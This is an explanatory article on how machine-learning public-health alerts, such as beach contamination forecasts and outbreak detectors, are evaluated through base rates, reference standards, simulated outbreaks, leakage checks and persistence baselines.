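# Validating Machine-Learning Public-Health Alerts and Using Them to Direct Laboratory Checks

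## How an automated health alert leads to a decision

Health authorities have traditionally learned of outbreaks from doctors' reports, and of contaminated water from laboratory tests. Both routes are slow, so many agencies also run computer systems that monitor faster sources of data, such as emergency-department visits, rain gauges or news stories, and send an alert when the data suggest a hazard. Some of these systems use machine learning to find patterns in past records that tended to accompany outbreaks or contaminated beaches, then look for the same patterns in new data. The authority's response to an alert can range from making a phone call to closing a beach.

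An *alert* is a machine-generated notice that a hazard may be present at a given place and time. The *event* is the real hazard, such as an outbreak or a contaminated beach. *Confirmation* is the field investigation or laboratory test used to learn whether the alert reflects a real event. Some agencies use "alert" differently. *Evaluation of a multi-component early warning system for pastoralist populations* describes a Médecins Sans Frontières surveillance project that followed the World Health Organization (WHO) in reserving "alert" for an event that staff have already verified and assessed for risk. English officials call the machine's notice an "alarm" and use "Alert" for the human decision that the alarm matters.

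Few papers document the use of AI in public-health practice. Kim, Austin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of Artificial Intelligence in the Control of Infectious Diseases*, read 69 candidate papers in full and kept 10 that did. They searched only one database, for English-language papers with an AI term in the title, so the true number is higher. Several of the papers they excluded described models that had not been used outside development.

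### Three kinds of system

Automated health alerts can come from counts or from medical records. England's syndromic surveillance service tracks symptoms without waiting for diagnoses. Every day it compares more than twelve thousand series, such as helpline calls about diarrhoea in one region, with the levels expected from the season and recent weeks (Lake, Colón-González and colleagues, 2019, *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service*). The model in *Integrated Deep Learning Surveillance of Unknown Pathogens with Pandemic Potential* classifies individual patients, using their radiology reports to identify pneumonia of unknown cause.

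Water-quality alert systems predict contamination before anyone measures it. Safeswim, which covers the beaches of Auckland, New Zealand, feeds rainfall, wind and other conditions into a model of each beach and updates its predictions at least every 15 minutes, according to its *About* page. Satellite systems similarly flag algal blooms from changes in a lake's colour.

Text-reading systems scan news, social media and official websites for reports of unusual illness. WHO's main tool of this kind is Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), which uses language-processing software to help analysts screen incoming items. *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* reports that the country's disease-control agency collected 99,945 items through EIOS between June and October 2023. Of these, 2,844 met its selection criteria, and 425 turned out to be events that might threaten the country.

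### One alert, from rain gauge to cancelled race

A dispute over evening swimming races at Takapuna Beach, in Safeswim's first summer, shows how an automated alert leads to a decision. NZ Herald reported that the beach's indicator was orange (still safe to swim) for the afternoon and red (unsafe) for the evening. Juniors swam at 5.50 pm, but a larger group could not race at 6.30 pm because the surf club would not support the event under red status. A resident who had seen no rain, spill or change of tide in between complained that a computer was making "illogical decisions based on a forecast rather than real data".

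The chain starts with incoming data, which in this case were wrong. The forecast put the rain at about 7.30 pm, but it fell at about 4 pm. Safeswim's models updated as rain-gauge readings came in, which is why the status changed during the day. Bad data can also prevent an alert. *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework* notes that surveillance systems under-detect in facilities with poor records. On a dashboard, a clinic that fails to send data can look much like one that has nothing to report.

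The model then turns the data into a score, either a probability or an estimated concentration of bacteria. At Takapuna, the predicted water quality began to worsen almost as soon as the rain fell. A model can only respond to causes that affect its inputs. In June 2023, a malfunction at a treatment plant released poorly treated sewage into the Chattahoochee River near Atlanta. The FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *AI Tool Predicts E. coli Contamination in Real Time* presents that spill as the kind of case its new model is for. But the model's inputs are rainfall, streamflow, turbidity (cloudiness), temperature and upstream conditions, and a plant can fail on a dry day. The college does not report what the model would have predicted that morning. Safeswim covers this gap by also allowing automated overflow alerts and manual staff reports to trigger a warning, as its *Frequently Asked Questions*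 explain.

The system next compares the score with a threshold and raises an alert if the score is higher. At Takapuna, the predicted bacteria level crossed the swimming guideline about an hour after the rain that caused the rise, so the warning came late. *Monitoring and real-time modeling of Escherichia coli bacteria for the Chattahoochee River* (Aulenbach and McKee, 2020) compared model predictions with samples and found that misclassification was most common when the bacteria count was close to the limit. Crossing a threshold does not always mean that an event is likely. The pneumonia model's threshold, for example, was a score of 0.08 on a scale that runs to 1.

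The alert has to reach people in a form they can use. Swimmers at Takapuna saw a colour change during an event, in dry weather, with no explanation that rain had fallen upstream and taken time to reach the beach.

Many systems include human review at this point, though the Herald's account of Takapuna mentions none. In England, an analyst scores each alarm on its size, whether it repeats a recent one, whether several data sources show it and whether it goes against the national trend. If the total is high enough, a consultant epidemiologist carries out a second stage of review, considering season, geography, age group and severity, and the service chooses "Alert", "Monitor" or "No-action". Of 67,505 alarms between August 2013 and October 2015, fewer than 600 have recorded scores from the second stage, and 62 ended as "Alert". When so few alarms lead to an alert, reviewers can dismiss a real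 event along with the others. They can also catch events that the statistical methods miss, and analysts had added about 0.1% of the entries by hand after noticing something themselves.

Confirmation often comes too late to help. Auckland's laboratory results took around 48 hours, and the Herald mentions no sample from the evening of the races, so nobody can say whether the water was unsafe. Disease investigations can be quicker. In December 2025 a system in Shanghai, one of many that now monitor Chinese hospital data, flagged three pneumonia patients in one residential community. Investigators found no close contact or common exposure among the patients and dismissed the cluster in under 24 hours, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026).

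The last step is the public decision. At Takapuna, a surf club made it within minutes, whereas WHO's procedure puts several human checks between the automated alert and the decision. *Global public health intelligence* (Hamblion, Saad and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the procedure with a media report of deaths from vomiting and diarrhoea in a province where cholera is rare. An analyst finds the article through EIOS, checks it against other sources and past trends, and consults cholera experts. WHO's country office confirms the outbreak with the health ministry the next day. A risk assessment then takes two to three days, after which WHO formally notifies member states.

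### Sensitivity, specificity and the base rate

How far anyone should trust an alert depends partly on the base rate of events and on the system's sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a city monitors 100 beaches for 100 days, which makes 10,000 site-days, and the water is contaminated on 1% of them. That 1% is the *base rate*, the share of monitored cases in which an event occurs. *Sensitivity* is the share of real events that the system flags, and *specificity* is the share of event-free cases that it doesn't flag. In this example, sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 95%.

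The system flags 90 of the 100 contaminated site-days and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 495 (5%) of the 9,900 clean ones. The city therefore receives 585 alerts, of which 90 are correct. The *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of alerts that reflect real events, is about 15%. The next example uses the same model but makes contamination ten times rarer.

| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.1% |
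|---|---|---|
| Contaminated site-days | 100 | 10 |
| True alerts | 90 | 9 |
| Misses | 10 | 1 |
| False alerts | 495 | about 500 |
| PPV | about 15% | about 2% |
| Accuracy of the system | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy of never raising an alert | 99% | 99.9% |

At the lower base rate, staff would visit more than fifty sites for every contaminated one they found. The number of false alerts barely changes with the base rate, because false alerts come from clean days, and nearly all days are clean. For the same reason, raising specificity usually improves the PPV more than raising sensitivity does. At a base rate of 1%, perfect sensitivity would raise the PPV only to about 17%, while a specificity of 99% would raise it to about 48%.

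A model with a PPV of 15% is useful for choosing where to send a sampler, because an alert raises the chance of contamination from 1% to 15%. Among site-days without an alert, only about 1 in 940 is contaminated. However, a 15% chance is not enough to justify telling the public that the water is contaminated.

The same effect explains why a system can look much better in a paper than in use. The pneumonia model has a sensitivity of 89.8% and a specificity of 97.0%, close to those in the example. Its other published scores imply that about one in nine reports in its test set was a true case, and that about 79% of its flags were right. In a hospital where one report in a hundred was a true case, about 23% of the model's flags would be right. If one in a thousand was a true case, that would fall to about 3%.

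Field results vary just as much. *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention* (Zhang, 2026) lists a PPV of 5.6% for community reports of Ebola in Sierra Leone and 95.3% for a text-message warning network in Yemen. Zhang's pooled average of 36% deserves less weight because it combines very different settings, and because the review has a single author and contains stray chatbot output in one of its tables.

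### Why overall accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a system classifies correctly. Press releases often report it, but it can be misleading. The table shows that a system that never raised an alert would be more accurate than the working one at both base rates, even though it would miss every event.

Lake and colleagues trained five classifiers to predict what English staff would decide about each alarm. The one they recommended matched the staff decision 99.1% of the time, but identified only 32 of the 62 alarms that staff had marked "Alert". Labelling every alarm "No-action" would have been about 99.3% accurate. The least accurate classifier, at 98.5%, identified the largest share of the alarms that staff had marked either "Alert" or "Monitor". The researchers call accuracy a poor indicator for public health.

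Accuracy is less misleading when events are more common, but readers still need the base rate to interpret it. Auckland Council's *Safeswim rolls out expanded beach and water-quality coverage for summer* (2025) reports an accuracy of 93% for a summer in which beaches were suitable for swimming 84.5% of the time. A sign that always showed green would have been about 84.5% accurate, enough to meet Safeswim's target of 80%. Safeswim did better, but its accuracy doesn't show how many unsafe periods it caught. If the two figures describe the same mix of days, the system caught every unsafe period if all its errors were false alarms, but only about 55% of them if all its errors were misses.

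Florida State University's *FAMU-FSU College of Engineering researchers develop AI tool to predict E. coli* is even vaguer. It reports that the model "identified unsafe conditions with approximately 85% accuracy", which could mean that it was right on 85% of all days or that it caught 85% of the unsafe ones. Catching 85% of unsafe days would be a respectable sensitivity, but being right on 85% of all days might be little better than always predicting "safe". At the cleanest of the three Chattahoochee stations that Aulenbach and McKee studied, 15.5% of samples exceeded the safety limit, so always predicting "safe" would have been right for 84.5% of them. At the other two stations, 30.3% and 33.6% of samples exceeded the limit, so 85% would be a real improvement.

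### Alerts that start an inquiry and alerts that act

Some alerts only prompt a person to check further. In a Tianjin hospital that Xinhua visited, a message on the doctor's screen recommended a hepatitis B test for a patient who had come in tired and nauseous. If the message was wrong, the result was one unnecessary blood test. England's alarms and WHO's media signals work the same way, and a low PPV is tolerable for such alerts as long as staff can keep up with the checks.

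Other alerts change what the public may do before anyone has checked them. Wisconsin lists "Nowcast Prediction" among the official reasons for a swimming advisory or a beach closure. Wisconsin DNR's *About Beach Advisories And Closings* calls such a notice "preemptive", since conventional laboratory analysis takes 18 to 24 hours and bacteria levels can change within a few hours. A model result can also lift a notice, so a beach can close and reopen without a laboratory result for either decision. Faster tests shorten the wait, and the city of Racine gets results in two to four hours at two of its beaches.

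The two kinds are less distinct in practice than on paper. Safeswim has no mandate to stop anyone swimming, as one of its staff told RNZ (2024); it gives people information and they choose. But the club at Takapuna treated red as an order, so the information worked as a closure for the racers. An agency that describes its alerts as advisory still needs to find out what schools, clubs and event organisers do when they see one.

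### What false alarms and misses cost

A false alarm at a beach can force a race to be cancelled or lose a hotel or canoe outfitter bookings at short notice. In a surveillance office, false alarms take up hours of an epidemiologist's day, and in England around 100 alarms arrive daily. Nasrin Alamdari, who led the Florida State work, warns that repeated advisories can also erode public trust and keep visitors away for years. People who have learned to ignore warning signs will also ignore the correct ones.

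When an alert system misses a hazard, people can fall ill. Safeswim's *Frequently asked questions* puts the risk of illness from a swim at under 2% when a beach shows green, and at more than 10% at places under permanent warning. If a beach as dirty as those places wrongly showed green and 300 people swam there, more than 30 of them could expect to fall ill, compared with fewer than 6 if the sign were right. With an infectious disease, the first missed patients go on to infect others, so the harm grows until someone notices.

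Alert systems can also miss far more outbreaks than their users think. *Epidemic surveillance in a low resource setting* tested the simple rule-based algorithm that the Solomon Islands used to monitor clinic visits. The algorithm detected about 12% of outbreaks that caused a small rise in cases and only about 41% of those that caused a very large one.

The fair comparison for a model's misses is what the authority would have missed without it, which for beaches is usually a great deal. Martin Neale, Safeswim's technical lead, cites a Californian study in which weekly sampling missed 70% of the times the water exceeded the guideline. At Red Beach, north of Auckland, only one of the 330 samples that a weekly programme collected between 1995 and 2017 exceeded the guideline, which Neale says gave a false sense of security.

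## Deciding what counts as a true event

Evaluators must decide which events were real before they can calculate a system's sensitivity or PPV. The *reference standard* is the test or judgement they treat as the truth when they score alerts. Evaluators use four kinds: laboratory results, outbreaks declared by an authority, expert judgements, and events they simulate themselves. In *Approaches to the evaluation of outbreak detection methods*, Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues (2006) reviewed 63 evaluations and found no agreed reference standard, although expert judgement was the most common.

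### The same alerts under two definitions

Yemen's electronic Disease Early Warning System, which uses fixed rules rather than machine learning, shows how much the definition of an event matters. Clinics send in weekly case counts, and the system texts health officials whenever a count reaches the threshold for that disease. *Assessment of electronic disease early warning system for improved disease surveillance* (Dureab, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) reports that the system sent 2,075 alerts in 2013, its first year. Staff verified 1,561 of these as true, a PPV of 75%, but the authorities confirmed only six outbreaks, or one for every 346 alerts.

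The two results differ because verifying an alert took much less evidence than establishing that there was an outbreak. Yemen had few working laboratories, so verification mainly meant checking whether the patients met the case definition, a list of symptoms used in place of a diagnosis, and whether there were enough of them to reach the threshold. The 75% therefore measures how often the clinics' reports passed these checks.

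The share of alerts that staff verified and the share confirmed as outbreaks also moved in opposite directions. By 2017 the network had grown from 98 health facilities to 1,982, and it sent 126,555 alerts that year. Staff verified 95.3% of them, the same figure that Zhang's review lists for Yemen. The authorities confirmed five outbreaks, about one for every 25,000 alerts. That ratio makes the system look worse than it was, since a national cholera epidemic would count as one outbreak but set off thousands of correct alerts. A district officer deciding whether to phone a clinic would still want the share verified, while a ministry deciding how many outbreak teams to hire would want the share confirmed as outbreaks.

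### Laboratory results and declared outbreaks

A laboratory result is the most direct evidence that a hazard is present in one patient or one bottle of water, but it is weaker evidence of an event. Three patients on a ward may have the same infection by coincidence, so one study in *Automated detection of hospital outbreaks* used molecular typing, which shows whether patients carry the same strain. A correct result can also come from a harmless source, as when BioWatch, the American air-sampling programme, detected bacteria that nobody had released. At a beach, a clean morning sample doesn't prove that an evening alert was wrong.

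Laboratory labels are also scarcest for rare diseases. *AI-Enabled Diagnostic Prediction within Electronic Health Records to Enhance Biosurveillance* describes models trained on confirmed diagnoses, whose accuracy rose with the number of confirmed training cases. Laboratories have results only for people someone chose to test, which distorts the scores if staff mostly test flagged cases.

Declared outbreaks avoid some of these problems, because an official has already judged that the cases belong together. *Supervised learning using routine surveillance data improves outbreak detection* (Zacher and Czogiel, 2022) used the outbreaks that German health offices must report by law. Zacher and Czogiel trained a model on weekly *Salmonella* and *Campylobacter* counts from more than 400 counties to estimate the probability that a county had moved from its normal state into an outbreak. They counted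 a week as an outbreak week if at least two of the county's cases belonged to a declared outbreak.

About 73% of the *Salmonella* outbreaks and 83% of the *Campylobacter* outbreaks involved only two or three cases, too few to raise a county's count noticeably. Every method that Zacher and Czogiel tested had low sensitivity when measured against the full list of outbreaks and did much better on those with four or more cases. They argue that the small outbreaks pose little threat to the public. That is reasonable for food poisoning, but two linked cases of a more dangerous disease could matter a great deal.

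Whether an outbreak is declared also depends on administrative rules. In Germany, a week with unusually many cases is not labelled an outbreak if it doesn't meet the legal criteria for reporting. In the United States, according to *Evaluating Completeness of Foodborne Outbreak Reporting in the United States, 1998–2019*, some states report any outbreak of two or more cases, while others report only those that the law requires. Some also count an outbreak at several locations as one, while others count it as several. These differences could give a model different scores in two neighbouring states even if it behaves the same way in both.

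### Expert judgement

For Lake and colleagues' five classifiers, the reference standard was what English staff had decided about each of the 67,505 alarms. The classifier that the researchers recommended uses naive Bayes, a method that treats each attribute of an alarm as a separate piece of evidence and multiplies the resulting probabilities. Lake and colleagues compared its output with the staff decisions:

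| Staff decision | Classifier: "Alert" | Classifier: "Monitor" | Classifier: "No-action" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Alert" | 32 | 22 | 8 | 62 |
| "Monitor" | 42 | 269 | 69 | 380 |
| "No-action" | 30 | 469 | 66,564 | 67,063 |

The naive Bayes classifier would have dismissed eight alarms that staff thought serious enough for an "Alert". It would have downgraded another 22 to "Monitor", a smaller error because staff would still be watching them. Another of the five classifiers dismissed only two, but it put 1,266 alarms in the top two categories, compared with 864 for naive Bayes, so staff would have had more to review.

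It is not known whether those eight alarms were real events. The 30 alarms that the classifier called "Alert" but staff did not act on could also be either classifier errors or events that staff overlooked. Lake and colleagues acknowledge that the recorded decisions "may not be correct in a public health sense". They add that it is hard to separate the truth of an alarm from the effects of acting on it. If a warning leads a hospital to contain an infection, no outbreak follows, and the warning can look false.

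Staff had left the decision blank for 66,913 alarms, and the researchers treated every blank as "No-action". Only about 150 of the 67,063 "No-action" labels therefore record a decision that staff entered. Most blanks probably meant that nothing was wrong, but an alarm that a busy analyst never reviewed would have received the same label.

The classifier's inputs included whether an analyst had called in a consultant epidemiologist and how that consultant had scored the alarm. These were among the most informative inputs, so the classifier was largely predicting the outcome of a human review from its intermediate steps. High agreement under those conditions is useful for training new analysts, one of the uses Lake and colleagues propose, but it isn't evidence that the classifier could find real outbreaks among alarms that nobody had reviewed.

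Evaluators who know an outbreak's true dates can test experts too. Texier, Farouh and colleagues (2016), in *Outbreak definition by change point analysis*, gave 15 surveillance specialists charts of daily case counts, each containing one simulated outbreak of at most 12 days, and asked when it began and ended. The specialists were wrong by an average of 7.5 days for the start and 6.6 for the end. With no background cases they were off by half a day, but for outbreaks of ten cases the error at the start averaged 13.4 days. The best of four algorithms had average errors of about five days. The specialists had only the counts, whereas a working epidemiologist can also phone a hospital.

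Experts identify large outbreaks more reliably than small ones. In *Determination of French influenza outbreaks periods between 1985 and 2011*, 57 influenza experts dated French epidemics over three rounds of questions and reached consensus on 23 of 26 seasons. In *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus*, epidemiologists in Western Australia agreed well with one another and differed from the nationally documented outbreaks only on the smallest events. Expert labels are therefore a reasonable standard for large seasonal epidemics but a poor one for the small clusters that an early-warning system is meant to catch.

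A standard set by experts can also favour the algorithms it is used to test. Siegrist and Pavlin, in *Bio-ALIRT Biosurveillance Detection Algorithm Evaluation*, describe a contest run for the US military on health records from five American cities. A panel of specialists identified 15 outbreaks in the test data, and the best algorithms found them all with one false alert every two weeks. But the panel had used a simple anomaly detector to help find the outbreaks, and nobody asked the local health authorities whether the outbreaks had really happened. The contest therefore showed that the algorithms could find unusual rises in the counts, but not that they could find real outbreaks.

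### Injecting artificial outbreaks

Simulation removes the doubt about when an outbreak began, because the evaluators put it there. It also helps when real examples are scarce. The team behind *Equine syndromic surveillance in Colorado using veterinary laboratory testing order data* turned to it after finding only a few outbreaks of common horse diseases in its records and none of rare ones. The usual method adds artificial cases to real data, so that the background keeps its natural noise. Mandl, Reis and Cassa, in *Measuring Outbreak-Detection Performance By Using Controlled Feature Set Simulations*, describe how to do it:

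1. Take a long series of real counts, such as daily visits to an emergency department. Fit the detection model to one part and keep the rest for the test.
2. Measure how far the model's forecasts usually miss. In their example, a department averages 140 visits a day and the forecast errors have a standard deviation of 20.
3. Choose the size of the outbreak. The range should run from almost nothing to at least twice the standard deviation, which here means up to 40 extra visits a day.
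4. Choose its shape and duration. A five-day outbreak could be flat (10 extra visits every day), linear (5, 10, 15, 20, 25) or exponential (2, 4, 8, 16, 32). Food poisoning might last under a week, and influenza for months.
5. Add the extra visits to the real counts, leaving gaps so that one outbreak doesn't affect the detection of the next. If the outbreaks start on days 1, 11 and 21, take them out after the test and insert new ones on days 2, 12 and 22, so that they fall on different background noise.
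6. Run the system on the unaltered counts and adjust its threshold until the number of false alerts is acceptable. Then run it on the altered counts and record the share of outbreaks it detects at each size.

Here is an exponential outbreak added to five invented days at that hospital:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real visits | 131 | 148 | 139 | 152 | 137 |
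| Added visits | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Total | 133 | 152 | 147 | 168 | 169 |

The outbreak brings in 62 extra patients, but the busiest day is only 29 visits above average. A system that raises an alert at 180 visits, which is two standard deviations above average, would miss it.

Evaluators can compare designs fairly because they control everything except the background. Mandl and colleagues found that using a week of data instead of a single day more than doubled a system's sensitivity without changing its specificity. In *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*, Jackson, Baer and colleagues (2007) compared six algorithms at the same alert rate on real counts from the Seattle area, to which they added 310 different simulated outbreaks, more than real outbreaks would ever have supplied.

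The method assumes that the background data contain no real outbreaks. That is safe for anthrax attacks but not for ordinary infections, and an alert about a real outbreak in those data would count as false. The artificial cases are also usually already in the right category when they are added. In a real emergency department, a receptionist might record a respiratory infection as "fever", and records can arrive days late. Systems that combine many kinds of data are even harder to test this way. Hicketier, Bach and colleagues (2025), in *Ensemble-labeling of infectious disease time series to evaluate early warning systems*, rejected simulation for COVID-19 systems that use data on people's movements because they saw no realistic way to simulate how those movements would change in an outbreak.

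For a new hazard, evaluators have to guess which symptoms patients will report, how soon they will seek care and how fast case numbers will grow. Detection depends on all three. A good result shows that the system would detect a hazard that matched those guesses. A new disease might instead spread for weeks among people with symptoms too mild to send them to hospital, and tests on emergency visits would not have revealed that the system could miss it.

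### Late, missing and wrong labels

Labels often arrive long after the data they describe. Zacher and Czogiel left the latest 26 weeks out of their training data because health offices might not yet have reported the outbreaks in them. Including those weeks would have trained the model to treat unreported outbreaks as normal. In Yemen in 2016, staff verified only 21% of the alerts about the most urgent diseases within 24 hours, and 16% had no response date. Al Baidha governorate produced many alerts for acute watery diarrhoea several weeks before the authorities declared a cholera outbreak in Sanaa, but nobody verified them in time. An evaluation that counted only promptly verified alerts would exclude them.

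Missing labels can make a system's PPV look too low and its sensitivity look too high. Suppose a region has 50 outbreaks in a year and the authorities record 30. A new system detects 40 of the 50 and also raises 20 false alerts. Large outbreaks are easier for everyone to notice, so 28 of the system's 40 detections are on the official list. Scored against that list, its PPV is 47% (28 of 60) instead of the true 67%, and its sensitivity is 93% (28 of 30) instead of the true 80%. The 12 outbreaks that only the system found are counted as false alerts, although they are the best reason for buying it. Watkins and colleagues identify this as a general weakness of scoring against historical records, and favour investigating alerts as they occur, along with any failures to alert.

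When there are no labels, researchers sometimes compute them from the case counts. *Combining digital data streams and epidemic networks for real time outbreak detection* (2025) smooths past data in several ways and labels a period as rising only if every smoothed version shows a rise. This gives reliable labels for obvious trends, but it leaves out periods when the trend is unclear, which is when an early warning would be most useful.

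Hicketier and colleagues, at Germany's Robert Koch Institute, tried three labelling algorithms on the same county-level COVID-19 data. One typically found fewer than 20 outbreaks or waves per county and another more than 80. The researchers combined the results by majority vote, which produced labels that broadly matched official wave dates at national level. They then trained a model on those labels and found that it beat an older algorithm. But they scored both against the same labels, which gave the model trained on them an advantage.

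### Matching alerts to events

Even with perfect labels, evaluators need rules for deciding which alert matches which event. They should set these rules before scoring, because the choice of rules can change the results and even which system scores best.

One rule sets the unit for counting detections, which can be a day, a week or a whole outbreak. In Hicketier and colleagues' county data, the older algorithm flagged only 16% of outbreak days but raised at least one alert in 69% of outbreaks, because it tends to flag single days and the labelled outbreak periods last for weeks. The second figure is more relevant to an agency that needs one timely warning. On Zacher and Czogiel's simulated data, their model outperformed Germany's existing algorithm when scored by outbreak week, but the two performed about equally when scored by whole outbreak.

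Repeated alerts cause a similar problem for PPV. If one outbreak sets off 20 alerts at neighbouring clinics and there are also 20 unrelated false alerts, half the alerts are correct. Grouping the 20 correct alerts into one event lowers the PPV to 1 in 21. *Laboratory-Based Prospective Surveillance for Community Outbreaks of Shigella spp. in Argentina* groups signals that overlap in space and time, which is closer to how an investigator would experience them.

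The time window determines whether an early or late alert counts. In the American military contest, an alert had to fall between the start of the outbreak and the date when the panel expected health officials to notice it anyway. This rule is demanding but sensible, since officials would have learned nothing new from a later alert. Hicketier and colleagues were more lenient towards early alerts and recorded their delay as zero days. If the window is too wide, a system that raises alerts constantly can get credit for outbreaks it did not predict.

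Evaluators also have to decide what delay to assign to an outbreak that the system misses. *Adaptive Sequential Surveillance of Infectious Diseases Under Limited Sampling Capacity* (2026) defines the delay as *d* − *a*, where *a* is the week the outbreak begins and *d* is the week of the first detection before it ends. If there is no detection, the delay is infinite. *Combining digital data streams and epidemic networks for real time outbreak detection* uses 60 days instead. A system that detects eight outbreaks after five days each and misses two has an average delay of five days if evaluators ignore the misses and 16 days if they count each as 60. Siegrist and Pavlin used the median, which is five days here even if the misses count as infinite. Because the median can stay low when a system misses a large minority of outbreaks, evaluators need to report sensitivity alongside it.

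The rule for place is the hardest to standardise, because systems cover areas of different sizes. A regional alert may be correct about an outbreak in one town and still leave investigators with dozens of other towns to search. *General Framework for Evaluating Outbreak Prediction, Detection, and Annotation Algorithms* (Abbood and Ghozzi, 2022) proposes dividing the data into small cells and converting each system's alerts into a probability of an outbreak in every cell. A less precise alert spreads its probability over more cells. Users can give some cells more weight than others, so an evaluator who chose the weights after seeing the results could still favour one system.

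## Testing an alert system before anyone acts on it

Once an agency has decided what counts as an event, it can test an alert system in stages. The early stages use past data and cost little. The later ones can take a whole season, but they reveal faults that tests on past data miss.

| Test | What the evaluators do | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Later period | Train the model on earlier years and score it on later ones | The model fits its training data too closely, or the hazard has since changed |
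| New places | Leave out whole beaches, hospitals or counties and score the model on those | The model depends on local patterns that don't hold elsewhere |
| Simple rule | Score a rule such as "same as yesterday" on the same data | The model is no better than what staff could do without it |
| Silent trial | Run the system on live data and record its alerts while nobody acts on them | Live data arrive late, incomplete or in a different form |
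| Limited use | Let staff act on alerts at a few sites, or only for minor decisions | People misread the alerts, ignore them or can't keep up |

### Keeping the future out of the test

A model can pass a test on past data because it had information that would not have been available on the day, a problem called *leakage*. If evaluators shuffle ten years of daily beach samples and set aside a random fifth for testing, then for about 96% of the test days the model will have trained on the day before, the day after or both. It can then score well by estimating a value between those of the neighbouring days, which is impossible in live use because the next day's sample doesn't exist yet. Training on earlier dates and testing on later ones prevents this.

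Some later information can still leak into a test when the data are split by date. Hospital records for a given day can keep filling up for a week, so the test has to use the counts as they stood that morning. A test of a day-ahead beach model needs the rain forecast issued at the time, because the rain that actually fell was not yet known. At Takapuna, the forecast missed the timing of the rain by three and a half hours.

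Evaluators can also leak information by tuning a system on the cases they later use to score it. Alsentzer, Ballard and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing 3 Outbreak Detection Algorithms in an Electronic Syndromic Surveillance System*, tested three standard algorithms on weekly counts of diarrhoea at Peruvian naval sites. Each algorithm detected all six outbreaks that field staff had confirmed at five sites. But the researchers had chosen the algorithms' settings by requiring perfect sensitivity at one of those sites, a clinic in Ancón, where two of the outbreaks happened. Those two detections were guaranteed, so only the other four tested the algorithms. The researchers acknowledge that they should have tuned the algorithms on more sites.

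### Leaving out whole places

An agency that buys a system from elsewhere needs to know how it performs in places that supplied none of its training data. Evaluators can estimate this by leaving one beach or county at a time out of the training data and testing the system there. They should leave out its close neighbours too, because when places share a storm or an epidemic, data from one carry information about the others.

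*Conditional superiorities and unaddressed bottlenecks*, a 2026 review of AI for detecting microbes in water, concludes that a model needs rigorous validation before it is used in a new environment. A researcher on the Florida State University project, which predicts *E. coli* in the Chattahoochee River, says that "communities without routine lab testing can still issue early warnings" with its model, but those communities would have the fewest samples for checking whether the warnings were right.

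Even neighbouring beaches can differ in which conditions best predict bacteria levels. *Wave-driven resuspension as the dominant environmental predictor of enterococci at Chicago beaches* modelled 18 beaches on one city's shoreline in 2026. Wave height and the time between waves were the strongest predictors overall, apparently because waves stir bacteria out of the sand. But the importance of each input varied so much from beach to beach that the researchers recommend separate models rather than a single regional one.

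### Sensitivity, false alarms and delay

A test should report three measures. *Event-level sensitivity* is the share of events for which the system raised at least one alert in time.

Staff can use the number of *false alarms per week* to estimate how much wasted work to expect. Specificity is harder to interpret because the same specificity produces more false alarms when the system monitors more places. The best two algorithms in Peru had a specificity of 99.1%, with seven false alarms in 785 weeks of site data. For the five sites together, that is one false alarm every 22 weeks. At the same rate, the 45 sites whose reports were regular enough for the algorithms would produce about two every five weeks. The third algorithm raised twice as many false alarms, often in the weeks after a large outbreak, when the counts were still unsettled.

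*Detection delay*, the time from the start of an event to the first alert, should be counted up to when staff could have read the alert, which can be well after the date on the data. An algorithm that runs on weekly counts, as in Peru, can't raise an alert until the week's reports are in. Some studies instead report *lead time*, which is how much earlier the system detected the event than people did without it. Zhang's review cites a New York system that used ambulance dispatches to detect respiratory outbreaks about 18 days before investigators recognised them.

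Developers have to measure sensitivity, timeliness and false alarms at the same threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more events and catches them sooner, but it also raises more false alarms. If a developer reports sensitivity at one threshold and false alarms at another, the system can't achieve both results at once.

### How few events limit certainty

Outbreaks are rare, so most tests contain only a handful. If a system detects 18 of 20, its observed sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. A system whose true sensitivity was 68% would detect 18 or more of 20 outbreaks about once in 40 such tests. The interval narrows slowly as events accumulate:

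| Events detected | Observed sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 100% | 40% to 100% |
| 6 of 6 | 100% | 54% to 100% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82% to 95% |

A region with five outbreaks a year would need 20 years to collect 100. The first row applies to the four outbreaks in Peru that the researchers had not used for tuning. Zhang's review likewise lists a system with a detection rate of 100% and an interval from 59% to 100%, as seven detections out of seven would give.

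Small numbers also make it hard to tell whether one system performs better than another. In Peru, one algorithm raised 14 false alarms and the others seven, but Alsentzer and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in performance.

These intervals assume that the events are independent. If one storm contaminates five neighbouring beaches, a single correct prediction of the storm's effect counts as five detections, and the interval calculated from all five will be too narrow.

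### Beating "same as yesterday"

The usual simple rule for a beach is persistence, which means assuming that the water is still over the limit if the latest sample was. Many beach managers already work this way because yesterday's laboratory result is all they have. They have no reason to switch to a model that doesn't do better than persistence.

The persistence rule sounds easy to beat because it misses every one-day exceedance and then gives a false alarm the day after. *Performance of a One-Dimensional Model of Wave-Driven Nearshore Alongshore Tracer Transport* cites a Los Angeles study in which bacteria often exceeded the limit for only one day.

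A persistence forecast, which assumes that the latest measurement still holds, can be hard to beat in practice. *Know Before You Go* (2023) tested nearly 400 models that forecast contamination at two California sites up to three days ahead. Overall, their sensitivity and specificity were similar to those of persistence. The models did better on the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen contaminated day higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

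A higher AUC means that the forecasts ranked days better across all thresholds. Swimmers benefit only if the agency can find a threshold at which the better ranking leads to more correct warnings or fewer false ones. The California forecasts also performed about as well three days ahead as a model that predicted same-day conditions, so a manager could plan staffing or warn a race organiser on Thursday about Sunday. But the best of 400 models will look good partly by luck, so anyone who picks it should test it again on data from a new season.

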